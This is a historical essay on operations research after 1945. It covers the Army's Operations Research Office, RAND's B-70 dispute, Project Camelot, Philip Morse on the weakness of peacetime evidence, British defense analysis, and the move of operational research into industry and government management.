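The Operations Research Office produced about 1,600 studies and 632 publications between 1948 and 1961. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who ran Army research and development in the late 1950s, reportedly said that the Army adopted most of the office's recommendations within a few years. But in August 1961 the Army ended its contract with Johns Hopkins University, and the office closed.

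The Office of Technology Assessment traces this to the university's refusal to remove Ellis Johnson as director of the Operations Research Office. INFORMS's *Operations Research Office/RAC* puts more weight on security and publicity. In its account, the trouble began with security clearances, which could take six months to a year. Johnson cleared people for highly classified material himself, at his own risk, and the Army commended him for it in March 1950.

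The Army was less pleased with the summer program Johnson set up for high school students. The students worked on classified problems, including the likely effects of an atomic attack on Washington, and some of the results reached the press. The *Washington Post* ran the headline "A-Attack to Kill 80%, 11 Boy Scientists Predict". Johnson also talked openly to reporters about the office's projects. According to his INFORMS biography, he lost the Army's support by expanding into subjects that were neither military nor governmental.

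The Office of Technology Assessment explains why the Army ended a whole contract to remove one man, Johnson, and INFORMS explains some of the reasons the Army wanted him gone. But INFORMS says that Johnson resigned after the Army declined to renew the contract, which makes his departure look like a consequence of that decision instead of its purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment is probably right that the purpose was to remove him. Kevin Woods (2011), in *Creating the Capacity for Innovation*, a history of the postwar Army based partly on Johns Hopkins's archives, reports that a group of Army officials approached the university's president, Milton Eisenhower, about replacing Johnson.

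Both accounts give too little weight to older complaints. Officers had complained since 1949 that the office's work was too slow and not focused enough on their needs. In Korea, officers running propaganda operations found its studies too general to use. Johnson believed that operations research should be "pioneering" and should not become a service for routine technical questions. He had to make this case again to each new group of staff officers, who raised the same objections. In a 1960 study of its own timeliness, the office argued that some delay was unavoidable in research and that the Army's demands for urgent studies were holding up everything else.

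The Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019) quotes Charles Shrader, who wrote a history of Army operations research. Shrader lists the Army's distrust of analysts, the timeliness and focus of the studies, and the office's ever-expanding interests, but ranks Johnson's "irascible personality" above them.

One study comes close to being a case in which an adverse finding hurt the office. The office's analysts had found large weaknesses in American defenses against bombers and missiles. In 1957 a White House committee on civil defense used their work, which Woods says was a major factor in the committee's call for massive new spending. The committee's report caused a political crisis for President Eisenhower. *U.S. News and World Report* interviewed Johnson in 1958 as the man behind a "top-secret" study. Army officers then had to answer public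 questions about national strategy when the Army was already at odds with the White House over almost everything else.

The finding embarrassed the administration more than the Army, and Woods presents the Army's objection as one about scope and publicity. The contract lasted more than three years after the committee reported, and none of these histories gives a finding against an Army weapon or policy as the reason for ending it. The evidence therefore suggests that the Army was punishing Johnson for choosing his own questions, speaking in public and being difficult, and the office for being slow. These were still sanctions against independence, which includes choosing one's own questions. Officers may also consider a director difficult because he refuses to work on what they want.

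By 1961 the Army could do without the office, because eleven Army agencies and commands were doing operations research themselves. Johnson's interest in military work had also faded. In 1960 he told Eisenhower that the office's funding might fall by almost 20 percent. To replace the money, he proposed a new organization, run with Howard University, to study African development. He expected the office's military work would no longer be pioneering in three years' time.

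Other universities could learn from this that they were free to defend a director but might lose the contract if they did. Analysts could find the outcome more reassuring, because almost everyone except Johnson kept their jobs.

### The Research Analysis Corporation

The Army created a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), which took over the office's staff, research program and leases on 1 September 1961. Salaries and conditions stayed the same. A few people resigned, and a senior member of the old staff joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate", but the work continued without much interruption. The main structural change was that the corporation answered to its own board of trustees instead of a university.

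The joke shows how at least one analyst understood Johnson's removal, but it is not evidence that the corporation's findings became more agreeable. Much carried over from the old office. The historian Hugh Cole, who had opened its Heidelberg branch, later became the corporation's president, and the corporation's staff kept publishing with university researchers and helping to edit the profession's journal. There is better evidence that the corporation had less freedom to choose its questions. According to INFORMS, the Army did not allow it to work on fundamental, long-range problems. This made it harder for the corporation to compete for large projects and pay its staff.

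The corporation's trustees spent the late 1960s and early 1970s trying to keep it open. The Army was cutting support for all its research centers and eventually said it would no longer sponsor the corporation as a federally funded center, though it offered to hire some of the staff. The trustees chose instead to sell the corporation's assets and contracts to a private company, General Research Corporation, in 1972. The Dupuy Institute writes that the Army sold the corporation, but in the other accounts the Army withdrew its support and the trustees made the sale.

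On 15 January 1973 the Army set up the Concepts Analysis Agency to do this work with its own employees. The Office of Technology Assessment inferred that the Army no longer considered its advisers' independence an issue. That may go too far, since the Army still bought studies from centers that the Air Force sponsored, and by 1984 was again sponsoring its own center, at RAND. But analysts at the new agency worked for the Army, as the wartime analysts had worked for their commands.

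The corporation's closure does not look like punishment for a finding. Vietnam had made military research unpopular, Congress had capped spending at the centers, and the armed services were generally unhappy with the analysis they received. If the corporation did relax and cooperate, it still closed eleven years later.

### RAND and the B-70 bomber

The Air Force wanted to build a supersonic bomber, the B-70. RAND did not support its position, which particularly annoyed some officers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, RAND's 1961 budget was at first cut in half as a result, to $7 million. The money was restored before the Defense Department's budget went to Congress, so the cut never took effect.

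This looks more like punishment for a disagreement than anything the Army did to Johnson's office. The Air Force wanted a bomber, RAND, its main research center, would not back it, and the threatened cut was large enough to force RAND to dismiss many of its staff. But only the Office of Technology Assessment's brief account, which relies on earlier histories of RAND, connects the threatened cut to the bomber. It describes a "failure to support" the bomber, which could mean a critical study or a refusal to endorse the aircraft. It does not identify who restored the money.

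The Air Force had also complained, in a 1952 study, that RAND was isolating itself from real weapons development. RAND avoided evaluating weapons and would not take part in analysis that might lead to a contract for a particular company. It had good reason, because judging manufacturers' proposals could have compromised the impartiality for which it had separated from Douglas Aircraft. The Air Force saw this caution as unresponsiveness, a complaint that appears in RAND's own official history. By the time of the B-70 dispute, RAND's relations with the Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, had been poor for several years.

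The cut began a long, difficult period in RAND's relations with the Air Force. RAND employed about 1,100 people in 1963, perhaps 900 of them on Air Force projects. Ten years later it still had about 1,000 employees, but only around 400 were doing Air Force work. Other clients had made up most of the difference, and by 1975 nearly half of RAND's professional working hours went to subjects outside defense. Unlike the Research Analysis Corporation, RAND could survive losing much of its original sponsor's business. But the Air Force resented RAND's work for other clients, so a center that seeks new clients to protect itself may give its first sponsor another reason to leave.

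Herman Kahn complained that RAND was becoming a captive of its client, the Air Force, whose own complaint was the opposite. He called RAND the "loyal opposition" and himself the "disloyal opposition". Kahn was setting up a rival, the Hudson Institute, and had an interest in making RAND look tame. His complaint also fits poorly with the Air Force's attempt, at about the same time, to halve RAND's budget for not cooperating.

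But both complaints could be partly right. A loyal opposition argues about which bomber to buy while accepting that the Air Force should have a large bomber force. RAND may have been independent enough to irritate the Air Force over the B-70 and still have shared more of the Air Force's assumptions than Kahn liked.

Analysts elsewhere could conclude from the episode that refusing to back a weapon its sponsor favored could put half a center's income at risk, but that someone in the Pentagon might restore the money.

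### The Special Operations Research Office

The Army also paid American University in Washington to run the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), where social scientists studied guerrilla warfare and foreign societies. In 1965 SORO was preparing its largest study, Project Camelot. Historian Joy Rohde's *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007) recounts what happened, based on the office's papers and government records.

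The researchers wanted to build a model that could predict when a society would break into violent revolution. They planned to list possible causes, test the list against 21 cases of internal war since 1940, study five unstable countries in depth, and then see whether the model worked in one more country. They expected this to take three or four years and cost $4 million to $6 million. The Army wanted help planning its operations in developing countries. Several of the researchers hoped instead that their work could turn American policy toward nonviolent ways of dealing with conflict.

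Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had arranged with the office to find out whether it could do research in Chile. In the spring of 1965, he told scholars there that the National Science Foundation was paying for Camelot. Johan Galtung, a sociologist teaching in Chile who had turned down an invitation to join the project, had a document that named the Army as its sponsor. Galtung exposed the lie, and Chilean newspapers of both left and right called Camelot a Pentagon plot. The American ambassador, who had known nothing about Nutini's visit, demanded an explanation from Washington. On 8 July Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, canceled the project hours before a congressional inquiry was to begin.

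Camelot ended before the researchers had started collecting data, so there were no findings to displease its sponsor. Rohde also rejects the common view that the project fell because scholars turned against military research. Many American social scientists defended it, and no American professional association publicly condemned it. In Rohde's account, the State Department used the scandal to regain some control over foreign policy from the Defense Department, whose research budget was far larger. State Department officials had been worried about Camelot for some time but could not stop it until the Chileans complained.

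The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment with much the same aim, to be carried out as a series of small studies that would not appear connected. The Army told SORO's staff to avoid catchy project names and to write in "plain 25c words". The Pentagon's research chief ordered them to classify documents that mentioned American involvement in other countries' internal conflicts, and to keep published studies from revealing their connection to the larger purpose.

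The researchers could no longer speak publicly about their program or contact foreign scientists without the Army's approval, and they needed clearance from the Pentagon for research that might affect foreign relations. Lyle McAlister, a subcontractor who studied Latin American armies, reported having had no restrictions until Camelot became a scandal. Congress cut the office's funds, which put as many as 50 jobs at risk. Several senior people left, including William Lybrand, the new director of research, who told the head of the office that his interests no longer fitted what it was becoming. The office changed its name in 1966, and the Army had shut it down by the early 1970s.

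The State Department also acquired a council to review government-sponsored research abroad. The council rejected only six of the 284 projects it considered in its first two years, but it attached conditions to 40 percent of those it considered in the first year. These conditions often meant more secrecy. Officials on the council asked whether a study might embarrass the government and did not consider its scientific quality.

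In this case the sponsor objected to the publicity, and responded by making the research harder to see. Galtung had got proof of who was paying for Camelot because the project was unclassified. An analyst at another center could conclude that the military would keep funding a controversial subject as long as outsiders heard little about it.

### Why adverse findings continued

Analysts continued to contradict official policy through the 1950s and early 1960s, and most kept their jobs, which suggests that depending on one sponsor is not enough to silence people. But few analysts were in a position to challenge policy. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the long-range strategic studies that challenged military policy brought federal research centers to public attention but never occupied more than 1 percent of their staff. Most of the others worked in laboratories or on engineering.

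A finding was also less dangerous when it displeased someone other than the sponsor. During the Korean War, the Operations Research Office persuaded the Air Force to use its B-29 bombers for tactical attacks at night. This was a success, but the office worked for the Army, which had good reason to want better air support.

Disagreement inside a sponsor could also protect analysts. Project CLEAR upset the vice chief of staff but pleased the chief. Someone in the Defense Department thought RAND was worth more than $7 million, whatever Air Force officers felt about the B-70. Such protection lasts only as long as the protector stays in office and interested. Army officers changed posts every few years, so Johnson had to keep finding new supporters, until he no longer seemed to have the energy for it.

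The surviving record of findings also leaves out studies that never began. Camelot's planners wanted to include the French-Canadian separatist movement. In May 1965, before the trouble in Chile, the State Department warned that this could damage relations with Canada. The Army agreed on 8 June to drop it, before there were any findings to suppress.

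## From battlefield data to sponsors' assumptions

The analysts who stayed in military work after 1945 kept their access to the files, but the files now held much less evidence about what happened in battle. An analyst who wanted to know how a new bomber would fare over the Soviet Union had nothing like the convoy records. He had to ask the designers how well it would fly and bomb, and intelligence officers how well the Soviets would defend themselves. The designers worked for the service that was buying the bomber or for one of its contractors, and the services had their own intelligence staffs. Much of the analysts' evidence now came from people with a stake in the answer, even though nobody had restricted the analysts themselves.

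### Morse on wartime and peacetime evidence

Philip Morse, an MIT physicist, directed the US Navy's Operations Research Group during the war and later became the first president of the Operations Research Society of America. In 1971 the society's journal published a report on a dispute over missile defense, and Morse wrote to the journal to object. In his letter, printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), he explains what analysts lost when they no longer had battles to study.

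Morse's wartime group found that designers nearly always overestimated their own weapons. When servicemen used a weapon in wartime conditions, it was usually about a third as effective as its designers had estimated. Intelligence estimates of the enemy's intentions and capabilities could be just as far off. Morse wrote that until reports from battle narrowed these uncertainties, even the most careful calculations could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten.

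To see how errors can grow to that size, suppose a planner has 100 bombers. Intelligence officers expect 90 percent of them to get through the enemy's defenses, and the designers expect 60 percent of those to hit the target, which gives 54 hits. If both estimates are three times too high, only 30 percent get through and 20 percent of those hit, which gives six. The predicted number of hits is then nine times too high, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. If one estimate were too high and the other too low, the errors would partly cancel, but in Morse's experience the designers' errors were nearly always in the same direction.

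Morse therefore had little patience with arguments over whether a calculation of missile losses was off by 5 or 25 percent. He pointed to the Apollo missions, whose elaborate calculations would have been useless without precise measurements of the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. Nobody could measure the inputs for a nuclear war that accurately, and he thanked God for it.

During the war, his group marked down the designers' figures until it could get data from operations, which it tried to do as quickly and cheaply as possible. In peacetime, analysts could still mark the figures down, but they had no battle data to check whether they had done so by the right amount.

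### The bomber study of 1949

The Air Force's plan for bombing the Soviet Union, and especially its long-range B-36 bomber, soon raised this problem. In October 1948 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how likely American aircraft were to get atomic bombs past Soviet defenses, and what effect the bombs would have. According to IDA's history of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, the Chiefs referred the first question to the Air Force, which replied in February 1949 that it could carry out its plan if it got priority for resources. A committee under an Air Force general studied the second question. It assumed for its study that every bomb would be delivered, and apparently got caught up in a controversy over intelligence about the Soviet Union.

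President Truman heard the Air Force present its plans that April and asked the Chiefs for a joint evaluation. They gave the work to the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, where Morse was the senior scientist. About two-thirds of the staff worked on it. The analysts visited the Strategic Air Command for a briefing by its commander, General Curtis LeMay, and asked both the Air Force and the Navy for the results of high-altitude interception tests. They still depended on the services for data, but these two services disagreed, and Navy fliers were claiming that they could shoot down the B-36.

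Morse recalled in his letter that the designers' figures for the B-36 were optimistic and that intelligence estimates of enemy capabilities varied widely from month to month. His staff first had to turn these guesses into realistic assumptions. Luckily, he wrote, enough of the officers and civilians had wartime experience to agree on how far to reduce the figures. The staff predicted that the bomber would be inadequate, and Morse believed that everyone, including LeMay, eventually accepted this.

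IDA's account supports the outline of this story but suggests that the veterans' corrections were less decisive. The ten-volume report, dated February 1950, covered the whole planned air offensive, in which older B-29s and B-50s would have done most of the bombing. The group doubted that the offensive could be carried out on the planned scale. It stressed the heavy dependence on overseas bases and weaknesses in aerial refueling, problems that analysts could largely identify from existing plans and forces. It also reported serious gaps in the intelligence on Soviet defenses and targets. Experienced analysts could recognize these gaps but had no way to fill them.

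When the group briefed Truman on 23 January 1950, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the president that the Chiefs had not specifically endorsed its conclusions. In a memoir that IDA quotes, Morse recalled that Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, beamed and told Truman that the group had found the B-36 to be a good plane. Truman snapped, "No, dammit, they said just the opposite." He agreed with Bradley that the results should stay secret.

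So analysts could reach an adverse finding in peacetime, even with data from the services whose plans were in question. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The president wanted an answer, the group included officers from rival services, and many of its members remembered how weapons had performed in the last war.

Morse complained that by 1972 a new generation of officers and analysts had arrived, many of whom had never seen deaths on the battlefield disprove their optimistic predictions. He said they too often accepted the assumptions of designers and intelligence staffs as "gospel truth" and made no allowance for the confusion of war. On this account, analysts could come to serve their sponsors' views without being timid or dishonest, just by calculating correctly from the numbers they were given.

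The complaint is plausible, but Morse named no studies that had gone wrong in this way, and he was writing as a critic in a bitter dispute. His remedy also has a weakness, because a correction learned from Second World War weapons might be wrong for a guided missile, and outsiders cannot easily check a veteran's judgment. Morse accepted that this was judgment and objected to calling it science. He thought members of Congress could assess the experience and realism of the people advising them as well as any technical expert could.

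### From studying operations to comparing future systems

The bomber study at least concerned an existing plan and mostly existing aircraft, but much of the later analysis dealt with more hypothetical forces and wars. In June 1951 a seven-man team at the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group finished a report of about 600 pages on whether the Allies could keep shipping moving despite Soviet submarines and mines. The report centered on war games about imaginary campaigns against shipping.

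Other teams looked for evidence in the Second World War. The group published historical studies of the war's airborne landings and fast carrier forces, then tried to estimate what such forces could do under current war plans. Its study of ground forces was the hardest. The staff complained that field trials, combat experiments and historical records were too sketchy or too unrelated to analyze systematically. E. Bright Wilson, by then the group's research director, asked what the Joint Chiefs wanted and whether the group could provide it. The ground forces study went through at least three leaders and took until 1955 to produce its one summary report.

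The Chiefs knew that studies could rest on doubtful assumptions. In 1955, when several organizations had already studied the air defense of North America, they asked the group to evaluate the assumptions and conclusions of those studies rather than produce a competing one. This was a sensible use of independent analysts, who could find that two studies disagreed because they had started from different estimates, though they could not determine which estimate would prove right in a war.

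Wartime analysts had started from the results of an operation. In what came to be called systems analysis, analysts start from a choice about future weapons or policies, such as where to base bombers that will enter service in several years, and build a model to predict the cost and performance of each option.

RAND's study of bomber bases, which Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues completed in the 1950s, is a leading example. They compared several systems of bases for the American bomber force of 1956 to 1961. For each system, they considered the distances from the bases to the targets, to the best points for entering enemy defenses, to the sources of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack them.

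The costs and benefits of each of these distances depended on the others. A base close to the Soviet Union reduced the cost of extending the bombers' range, but the enemy could reach it more easily and destroy more of the bombers on the ground. The route to the target also affected how the enemy might arrange its fighters and how many bombers those fighters would shoot down. The analysts therefore had to estimate how all these factors together affected costs and losses. They could measure the distances on a map, but their estimates of the losses depended on assumptions about a Soviet attack that had never taken place.

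Analysts had a good reason to accept such assumptions. A government has to decide which bombers and bases to build years before it can see how they perform, so if analysts waited for battlefield data, it would have to decide without any analysis. Building a model also forces analysts to state their assumptions, so a critic can change one and see whether the preferred option changes too. But the critic needs the model and the data to do this, and in secret work the sponsor usually decided who could have them.

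Cost also became a larger part of the work. The Navy's Operations Evaluation Group hired economists in the 1950s, and the Army's Operations Research Office began analyzing costs late in that decade. Robert McNamara put new emphasis on cost-effectiveness when he became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, cost analysis became part of every study center's work. All the services adopted a budgeting system that RAND had developed, and in August 1965 President Johnson extended it to the rest of the federal government.

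Some of the numbers these studies needed could not have come from a battlefield. *Dispersal, Deterrence, and Damage*, a 1961 article in the American society's journal, considers a proposal to keep some alert bombers at the airfields of large cities. This would give an enemy more targets to destroy in a first strike and save the cost of new bases, but also make the cities urgent targets. Weighing these effects requires an estimate of how likely deterrence is to work and a judgment of how much worse one outcome of a war would be than another. The calculation will look equally exact whether a sponsor supplies both numbers or an analyst guesses what the sponsor would accept.

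Douglas Brooks, who also wrote to the journal about the 1971 report, proposed a way to rely less on uncertain numbers. He had long believed it was virtually impossible to predict precisely how hypothetical weapons would perform at some remote date, so he wanted analysts to judge a nuclear deterrent by measures that did not depend on the details of its performance. Brooks thought the American deterrent had become robust in this way about ten years earlier, mainly because of its missile submarines, and that planners should preserve that robustness. If a deterrent would still work under pessimistic estimates, an error in the designers' figures matters much less. But analysts cannot use this approach to settle a close choice between two weapons, which is often what a sponsor is paying them to help with.

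### Analysts who still went into the field

Some analysts still worked close to military operations after 1945. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Army's Operations Research Office quickly sent people to study it. Its director, Ellis Johnson, led the first team of four into the battle area. Within a few months there were eight teams with 40 analysts, and more than 100 of the office's staff, subcontractors and consultants worked in Japan and Korea during the war or immediately afterward. Many had never served in the military, and one had to be rescued after being shot down behind enemy lines.

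These analysts could collect evidence for themselves. They tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank on the ground to find out what had knocked it out, so they did not have to rely only on the claims of pilots or weapon designers. They also evaluated air support for troops and the effect of propaganda leaflets. S. L. A. Marshall, a military writer and consultant to the office, prepared a guide to Chinese tactics, which the Army immediately distributed down to platoon level. The office's study of racial integration also depended partly on such fieldwork.

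Budget cuts had led the Navy to suspend almost all of its analysts' field programs before the war. During the fighting, its Operations Evaluation Group grew from just under 40 scientists to just under 60, and one of them died in combat. The group worked mainly on bombardment from ships and aircraft and on attacks against enemy supply lines. Being close to the fighting helped it count the attacks, but it had no reliable way to tell how much they had weakened the enemy. The same problem returned in Vietnam, where the analysts compiled monthly statistics on air operations.

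RAND kept to its long-term problems during the Korean War, and its own histories leave the war out. The Air Force also had less need of analysts' help in the war, because it already had well-developed bombing doctrines from the Second World War. Analysts at RAND and in the Army's field teams therefore worked with very different kinds of evidence. Morse's complaint about inexperienced analysts fits RAND's work better than the field teams' work.

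The Navy's analysts later became more closely involved with operations. In 1962, 18 of the Operations Evaluation Group's 56 scientists, or about 32 percent, were in the field. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the share in the field had never been much above 30 percent before 1970, and that it then rose rapidly to more than half. The group had about 55 analysts in 1977, so this meant roughly 30 people. Over the same period the Center for Naval Analyses, which had absorbed the group, studied naval exercises for lessons about fighting the Soviet navy. Exercises are a better test than a designer's estimate because they use real ships and crews, but other Americans have to play the enemy.

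The field program still exists and is now run by CNA. CNA's *Field Program* page describes postings of two to three years with carrier strike groups, Marine expeditionary forces and larger commands. Dozens of analysts hold these posts at any time, and CNA sends more during a crisis or conflict. The analysts help commanders with current operations, collect data, and identify questions for study after the fighting ends. Budget material on the procurement site HigherGov also lists analysts at several Marine Corps commands.

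These embedded analysts work inside the organization whose decisions they study, close to the people who make them. Their permanent employer, CNA, is outside the Navy and the Marine Corps. But posting an analyst with a commander restores access to evidence without making it any easier to criticize that commander. The wartime sections had the same difficulty.

Not every embedded post provides evidence from the field, either. For about 70 years, CNA has also placed analysts it calls scientific analysts in the Navy Department's headquarters offices. CNA's *Scientific Analysts* says they attend staff meetings and produce quick analyses on request, often using earlier CNA studies. They can learn a great deal about how officials think, but working in the Pentagon gives them little chance to observe weapons in use.

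The naval program is a strong exception to the claim that postwar analysts lost contact with operations. It lasted because the Navy kept paying for it and commanders kept accepting the analysts. Its analysts could also study ships at sea in peacetime, whereas those who studied nuclear war could not observe one.

### British defense analysis after 1945

Britain kept much of its operational research inside government rather than in separate centers like the American ones, but its analysts faced the same shortage of evidence. Analysts for the British Army of the Rhine, the force stationed in West Germany, spent much of the Cold War modelling a battle against the Soviet Union and its allies. They had no combat data on the use of nuclear weapons against armies in the field, so they developed a series of war games. For the Royal Navy, other analysts studied how a global war might unfold.

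In 1965 the Ministry of Defence brought much of this work together in the Defence Operational Analysis Establishment. This put some distance between the analysts and the individual services, but the ministry was still responsible for the policies and weapons they studied. The war games changed with NATO's strategy. That was reasonable, since commanders needed to know how the current plan might work, but analysts who design a game around a strategy may take for granted some of the assumptions that most need testing.

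In 1972 the establishment used a series of war games set in central Europe to check a simpler model of how NATO would deploy its forces. If the results agreed, the establishment could use the simpler model in place of the games, but both might still be unlike a real war, especially if they used the same estimates of Soviet strength.

The problem was most serious for the V-bombers, the Valiant, Vulcan and Victor jets that carried Britain's nuclear bombs. *Reflections on the V-Force*, an article in an RAF journal, recounts that a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard had anticipated fast, high-flying jet bombers in July 1945, before the attack on Hiroshima. The bombers would deter the Soviet Union only if enough of them could survive an attack on their airfields and then get through Soviet defenses.

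*V is for vulnerable*, an article by the historians Godwin and Kirby (2009) on operational research and the bombers, takes its title from this weakness. Papers from the period show that analysts studied several aspects of it. In 1956 they studied how flying low would affect the Valiant's range. In 1959 they examined which targets the bombers could cover from remote overseas bases, and in 1961 they calculated the minimum warning of a missile attack that a new radar station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire could provide.

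Much of this work had better evidence behind it than a prediction of who would win a war. Analysts could measure the fuel a Valiant burned at low altitude and calculate when a missile on a given path would come within radar range. But they had to rely on intelligence for the number of missiles the Soviets would fire and the quality of Soviet air defenses. A study could therefore give a precise warning time and still leave great uncertainty about how many bombers would reach their targets.

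The V-bombers never flew a nuclear attack, so nobody can compare the predictions with real results. The question in the RAF article's subtitle is whether the force was "operationally compromised" but still geopolitically important. The force's deterrent value depended partly on what Soviet leaders believed, which British analysts could not observe either.

After the Cold War, British forces undertook long operations in the former Yugoslavia, the Middle East and Afghanistan. Military operational research changed considerably because analysts once again had ongoing operations to study.

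## How operational research became a service to management in industry and government

Some of the scientists who left war work in 1945 hoped to use operational research for much more than advising generals. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist who had worked on plans for the invasion of Europe, believed operational research had changed the relations between science, the state and society. According to William Thomas in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), Bernal thought a new epoch had begun in which people could plan human progress intelligently. In *Science and the Humanities*, he wrote of replacing "chaotic and inhuman competition" with "a democratically planned community".

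In a market, prices help determine how much coal goes to steelworks and how much to households. A planned economy needs another way to calculate this, and the historian David Edgerton explains in *David Edgerton*, a 2021 interview for The Santiago Boys, that Bernal hoped operational research could provide one. Not everyone thought he had shown how, and *Scientists in Society*, a 1949 Spectator review of his collected essays, criticized eminent scientists writing about politics for accepting vague generalities they would reject in their own science.

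American ambitions could be just as large. In March 1951 Ellis Johnson of the Army's Operations Research Office suggested setting up an operational research group at the White House to tackle "national political objectives". He was speaking to a National Research Council committee that wanted to spread the work beyond the armed forces. The committee's report that year, *Operations Research*, was more cautious. It called for analysts "built in at the top" of an organization, with free access to information and a duty to examine any relevant question. But it defined their task as helping organizations to carry out "their basic purposes", so they could question almost anything a company did but not its purpose. It also left every decision to the administrator.

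### Cecil Gordon and postwar planning

In Britain, the geneticist Cecil Gordon tried to put something like Bernal's hope into practice. He had worked in Coastal Command's operational research section, where his study of aircraft maintenance gave the RAF many more flying hours a month without adding maintenance staff. After the war he ran an operational research unit at the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce and industry. *Operational Research at the Crossroads* (Rosenhead, 1989), a study of Gordon's career, lists him as one of four men at the London dinner that led to the founding of the Operational Research Club in 1948, along with Patrick Blackett, Henry Tizard and Charles Goodeve, who are all far better known today. The club became the Operational Research Society in 1953.

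Jonathan Rosenhead, who wrote that study, is an operational researcher of the left. In The Santiago Boys' *Jonathan Rosenhead*, another 2021 interview, he credits Gordon's unit with the coupon system, which shared out goods by need instead of ability to pay. He calls this the most radical work the government did after the war. Clothes rationing by coupon had begun in 1941, so the unit could have developed the system but probably did not invent it. The unit also had little time to develop it, because clothes rationing ended in 1949.

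By then Gordon had gone; Rosenhead says the government threw him out in 1948, during a red scare. *Swords into ploughshares* (1991), an article on Gordon's part in the move to civilian work, describes the "virtual ejection" of operational research from government by 1950. It presents the episode as the defeat of an attempt to find a rational alternative to markets for coordinating the economy.

In January 1949 Herbert Morrison, the minister who spoke for the government on science, assured the House of Commons that departments would encourage firms to take up operational research. Hansard (1949), the record of Parliament, records that he praised the research associations for cotton, for iron and steel, and for boots and shoes. The government's Committee on Industrial Productivity, whose working party had included Gordon, had already advised him on what the method could do for industry. So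 the government was recommending operational research to manufacturers while its own departments were giving it up. This fits Rosenhead's view that a political project failed, not the method itself, since a boot factory could use operational research without anyone having to replace the market.

Gordon's politics can explain why he lost his post, but they explain less well why no other department wanted a unit. Thomas's explanation is that advocates of operational research often underrated the people who already advised on high-level decisions, and so had trouble showing what they could add.

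Operational research returned to the civil departments in the 1960s. *Applications in government policy making* describes new groups in the Treasury and the larger departments, and links them to official reports on public spending in 1961 and the civil service in 1968. The number of government analysts grew again under Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s. According to Rosenhead, by then they mostly devised indicators of how well projects were going, and seldom helped decide which projects the government should have.

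Thatcher's government also used operational research to create markets, whereas Gordon had wanted it to replace the market forty years earlier. When the government privatized electricity, every supplier fed power into the same lines, so customers could not physically draw power from one particular supplier. The government paid consultants to build models that allocated the power as if each supplier had its own cables.

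### Coal, steel and American industry

Coal and steel were the main civilian industries to use operational research in Britain. The National Coal Board, which ran the nationalized mines, had a Field Investigations Group that did operational research under another name. Goodeve directed the steel industry's joint research association and employed many analysts there. Large companies then formed their own groups. Stafford Beer, who had started as a production controller at United Steel, built a group of young, unconventional people in two Victorian houses near the company's headquarters.

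Rosenhead joined that group just after Beer left it. He spent much of his time at the steelworks measuring things and talking to people, so he had plenty of evidence. The group built a computer simulation of steelmaking that drew random times for an ingot to leave the furnace and pass through each later stage. By running it for long enough, they could see whether a change such as adding a second crane would make a real difference to production. By about 1962 managers were coming in to play the simulation as a game, making decisions and watching the results.

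*Spreading the gospel of management science* (2000) examines the problems that analysts met in two of the largest steel companies, and questions the outside impression that the industry had welcomed them. Rosenhead recalled that United Steel's senior managers had spent their lives working their way up, and that few of Beer's ideas survived once he was no longer there to argue for them. In British industry generally, Rosenhead told The Santiago Boys, analysts worked with production controllers, not managing directors.

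In the United States, the National Research Council committee found in 1951 that civilian operational research went on "only sporadically in isolated organizations". One of its examples was a department store where a theoretical astronomer worked out whether newspaper advertising raised sales and profits across the whole store. The committee admitted that work on the use of machinery overlapped with industrial engineering, which American companies already had plenty of.

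Thomas argues in his CASTAC essay that this competition shaped the whole civilian profession. Managers, management consultants and cost accountants had been studying business problems for years, and a physicist offering general scientific method had little to add. Analysts did better with new mathematical tools. Linear programming, for instance, finds the best mix of activities within fixed limits. A refinery could use it to decide how to blend gasoline, and a distributor could use it to decide which warehouse should supply which customer. Thomas suggests that when the profession narrowed its work to such tools, it may have been keeping what was valuable and dropping the rest.

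If he is right, analysts ended up with small technical questions largely because they answered those better than anyone else did, and no client had to demand obedience. But the larger questions may still have mattered, and an analyst hired for a technique is in a weak position to raise them.

### From a manager's request to the next job

In 1986 a commission of the Operational Research Society reported that practically all operational research was done for someone other than the analyst, mostly by staff groups working for managers in the same organization. *A critique of the practice and methodology of operational research* (Jones, 1993), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with practitioners, describes the work as a kind of consultancy. A manager brings a problem to the group, and together they agree on what the study will cover. The group builds a model and reports its results, and the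 manager decides what to do. The group then needs that manager, or another who has heard good things about its work, to bring it the next problem.

A small job from the early 1980s shows how a manager's request can set the aim of a study. Robert Dyson, an academic at Warwick University, recalls it in *Operational Research in Seven Decades*. His former student Gordon Pearson managed a peat bog at Chat Moss, between Manchester and Liverpool, and asked how to increase its output. Someone might have asked whether the company should dig more peat at all, but Dyson notes that this was before people frowned on using peat for compost.

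Dyson thought a simulation would have been appropriate, but Pearson wanted something quick and easy, and a simulation would have taken too long and cost too much. They chose a method that rates causes and effects as strong, medium or weak instead of measuring them. This was sensible for the job, but a manager who sets the time and budget also limits how far an analyst can move beyond the original question, usually without meaning to.

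Dyson fixed the aim more firmly when he built the model, because he first chose a measure of performance, the output of peat. Pearson and the operations staff helped him list what affected output, including how workers cut the peat, the transport on the site and the space for stock. They rated how strongly each factor affected output and how easily the manager could change it. The study ranked changes by their effect on output, so its diagram could not have included an objection to raising output.

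Dyson's report recommended cutting the peat with rotavators, improving the transport, storing more stock and hiring the extra labor this would need. Pearson's side accepted everything except the rotavators. If these failed, it would be hard to go back to cutting blocks, a risk the ratings had not covered. The client's objection improved the analysis, and Dyson came to see that it was important to ask whether a change could be reversed. But by then it was too late to challenge the aim of producing more peat, since the manager had paid for advice on how to do that and now had it.

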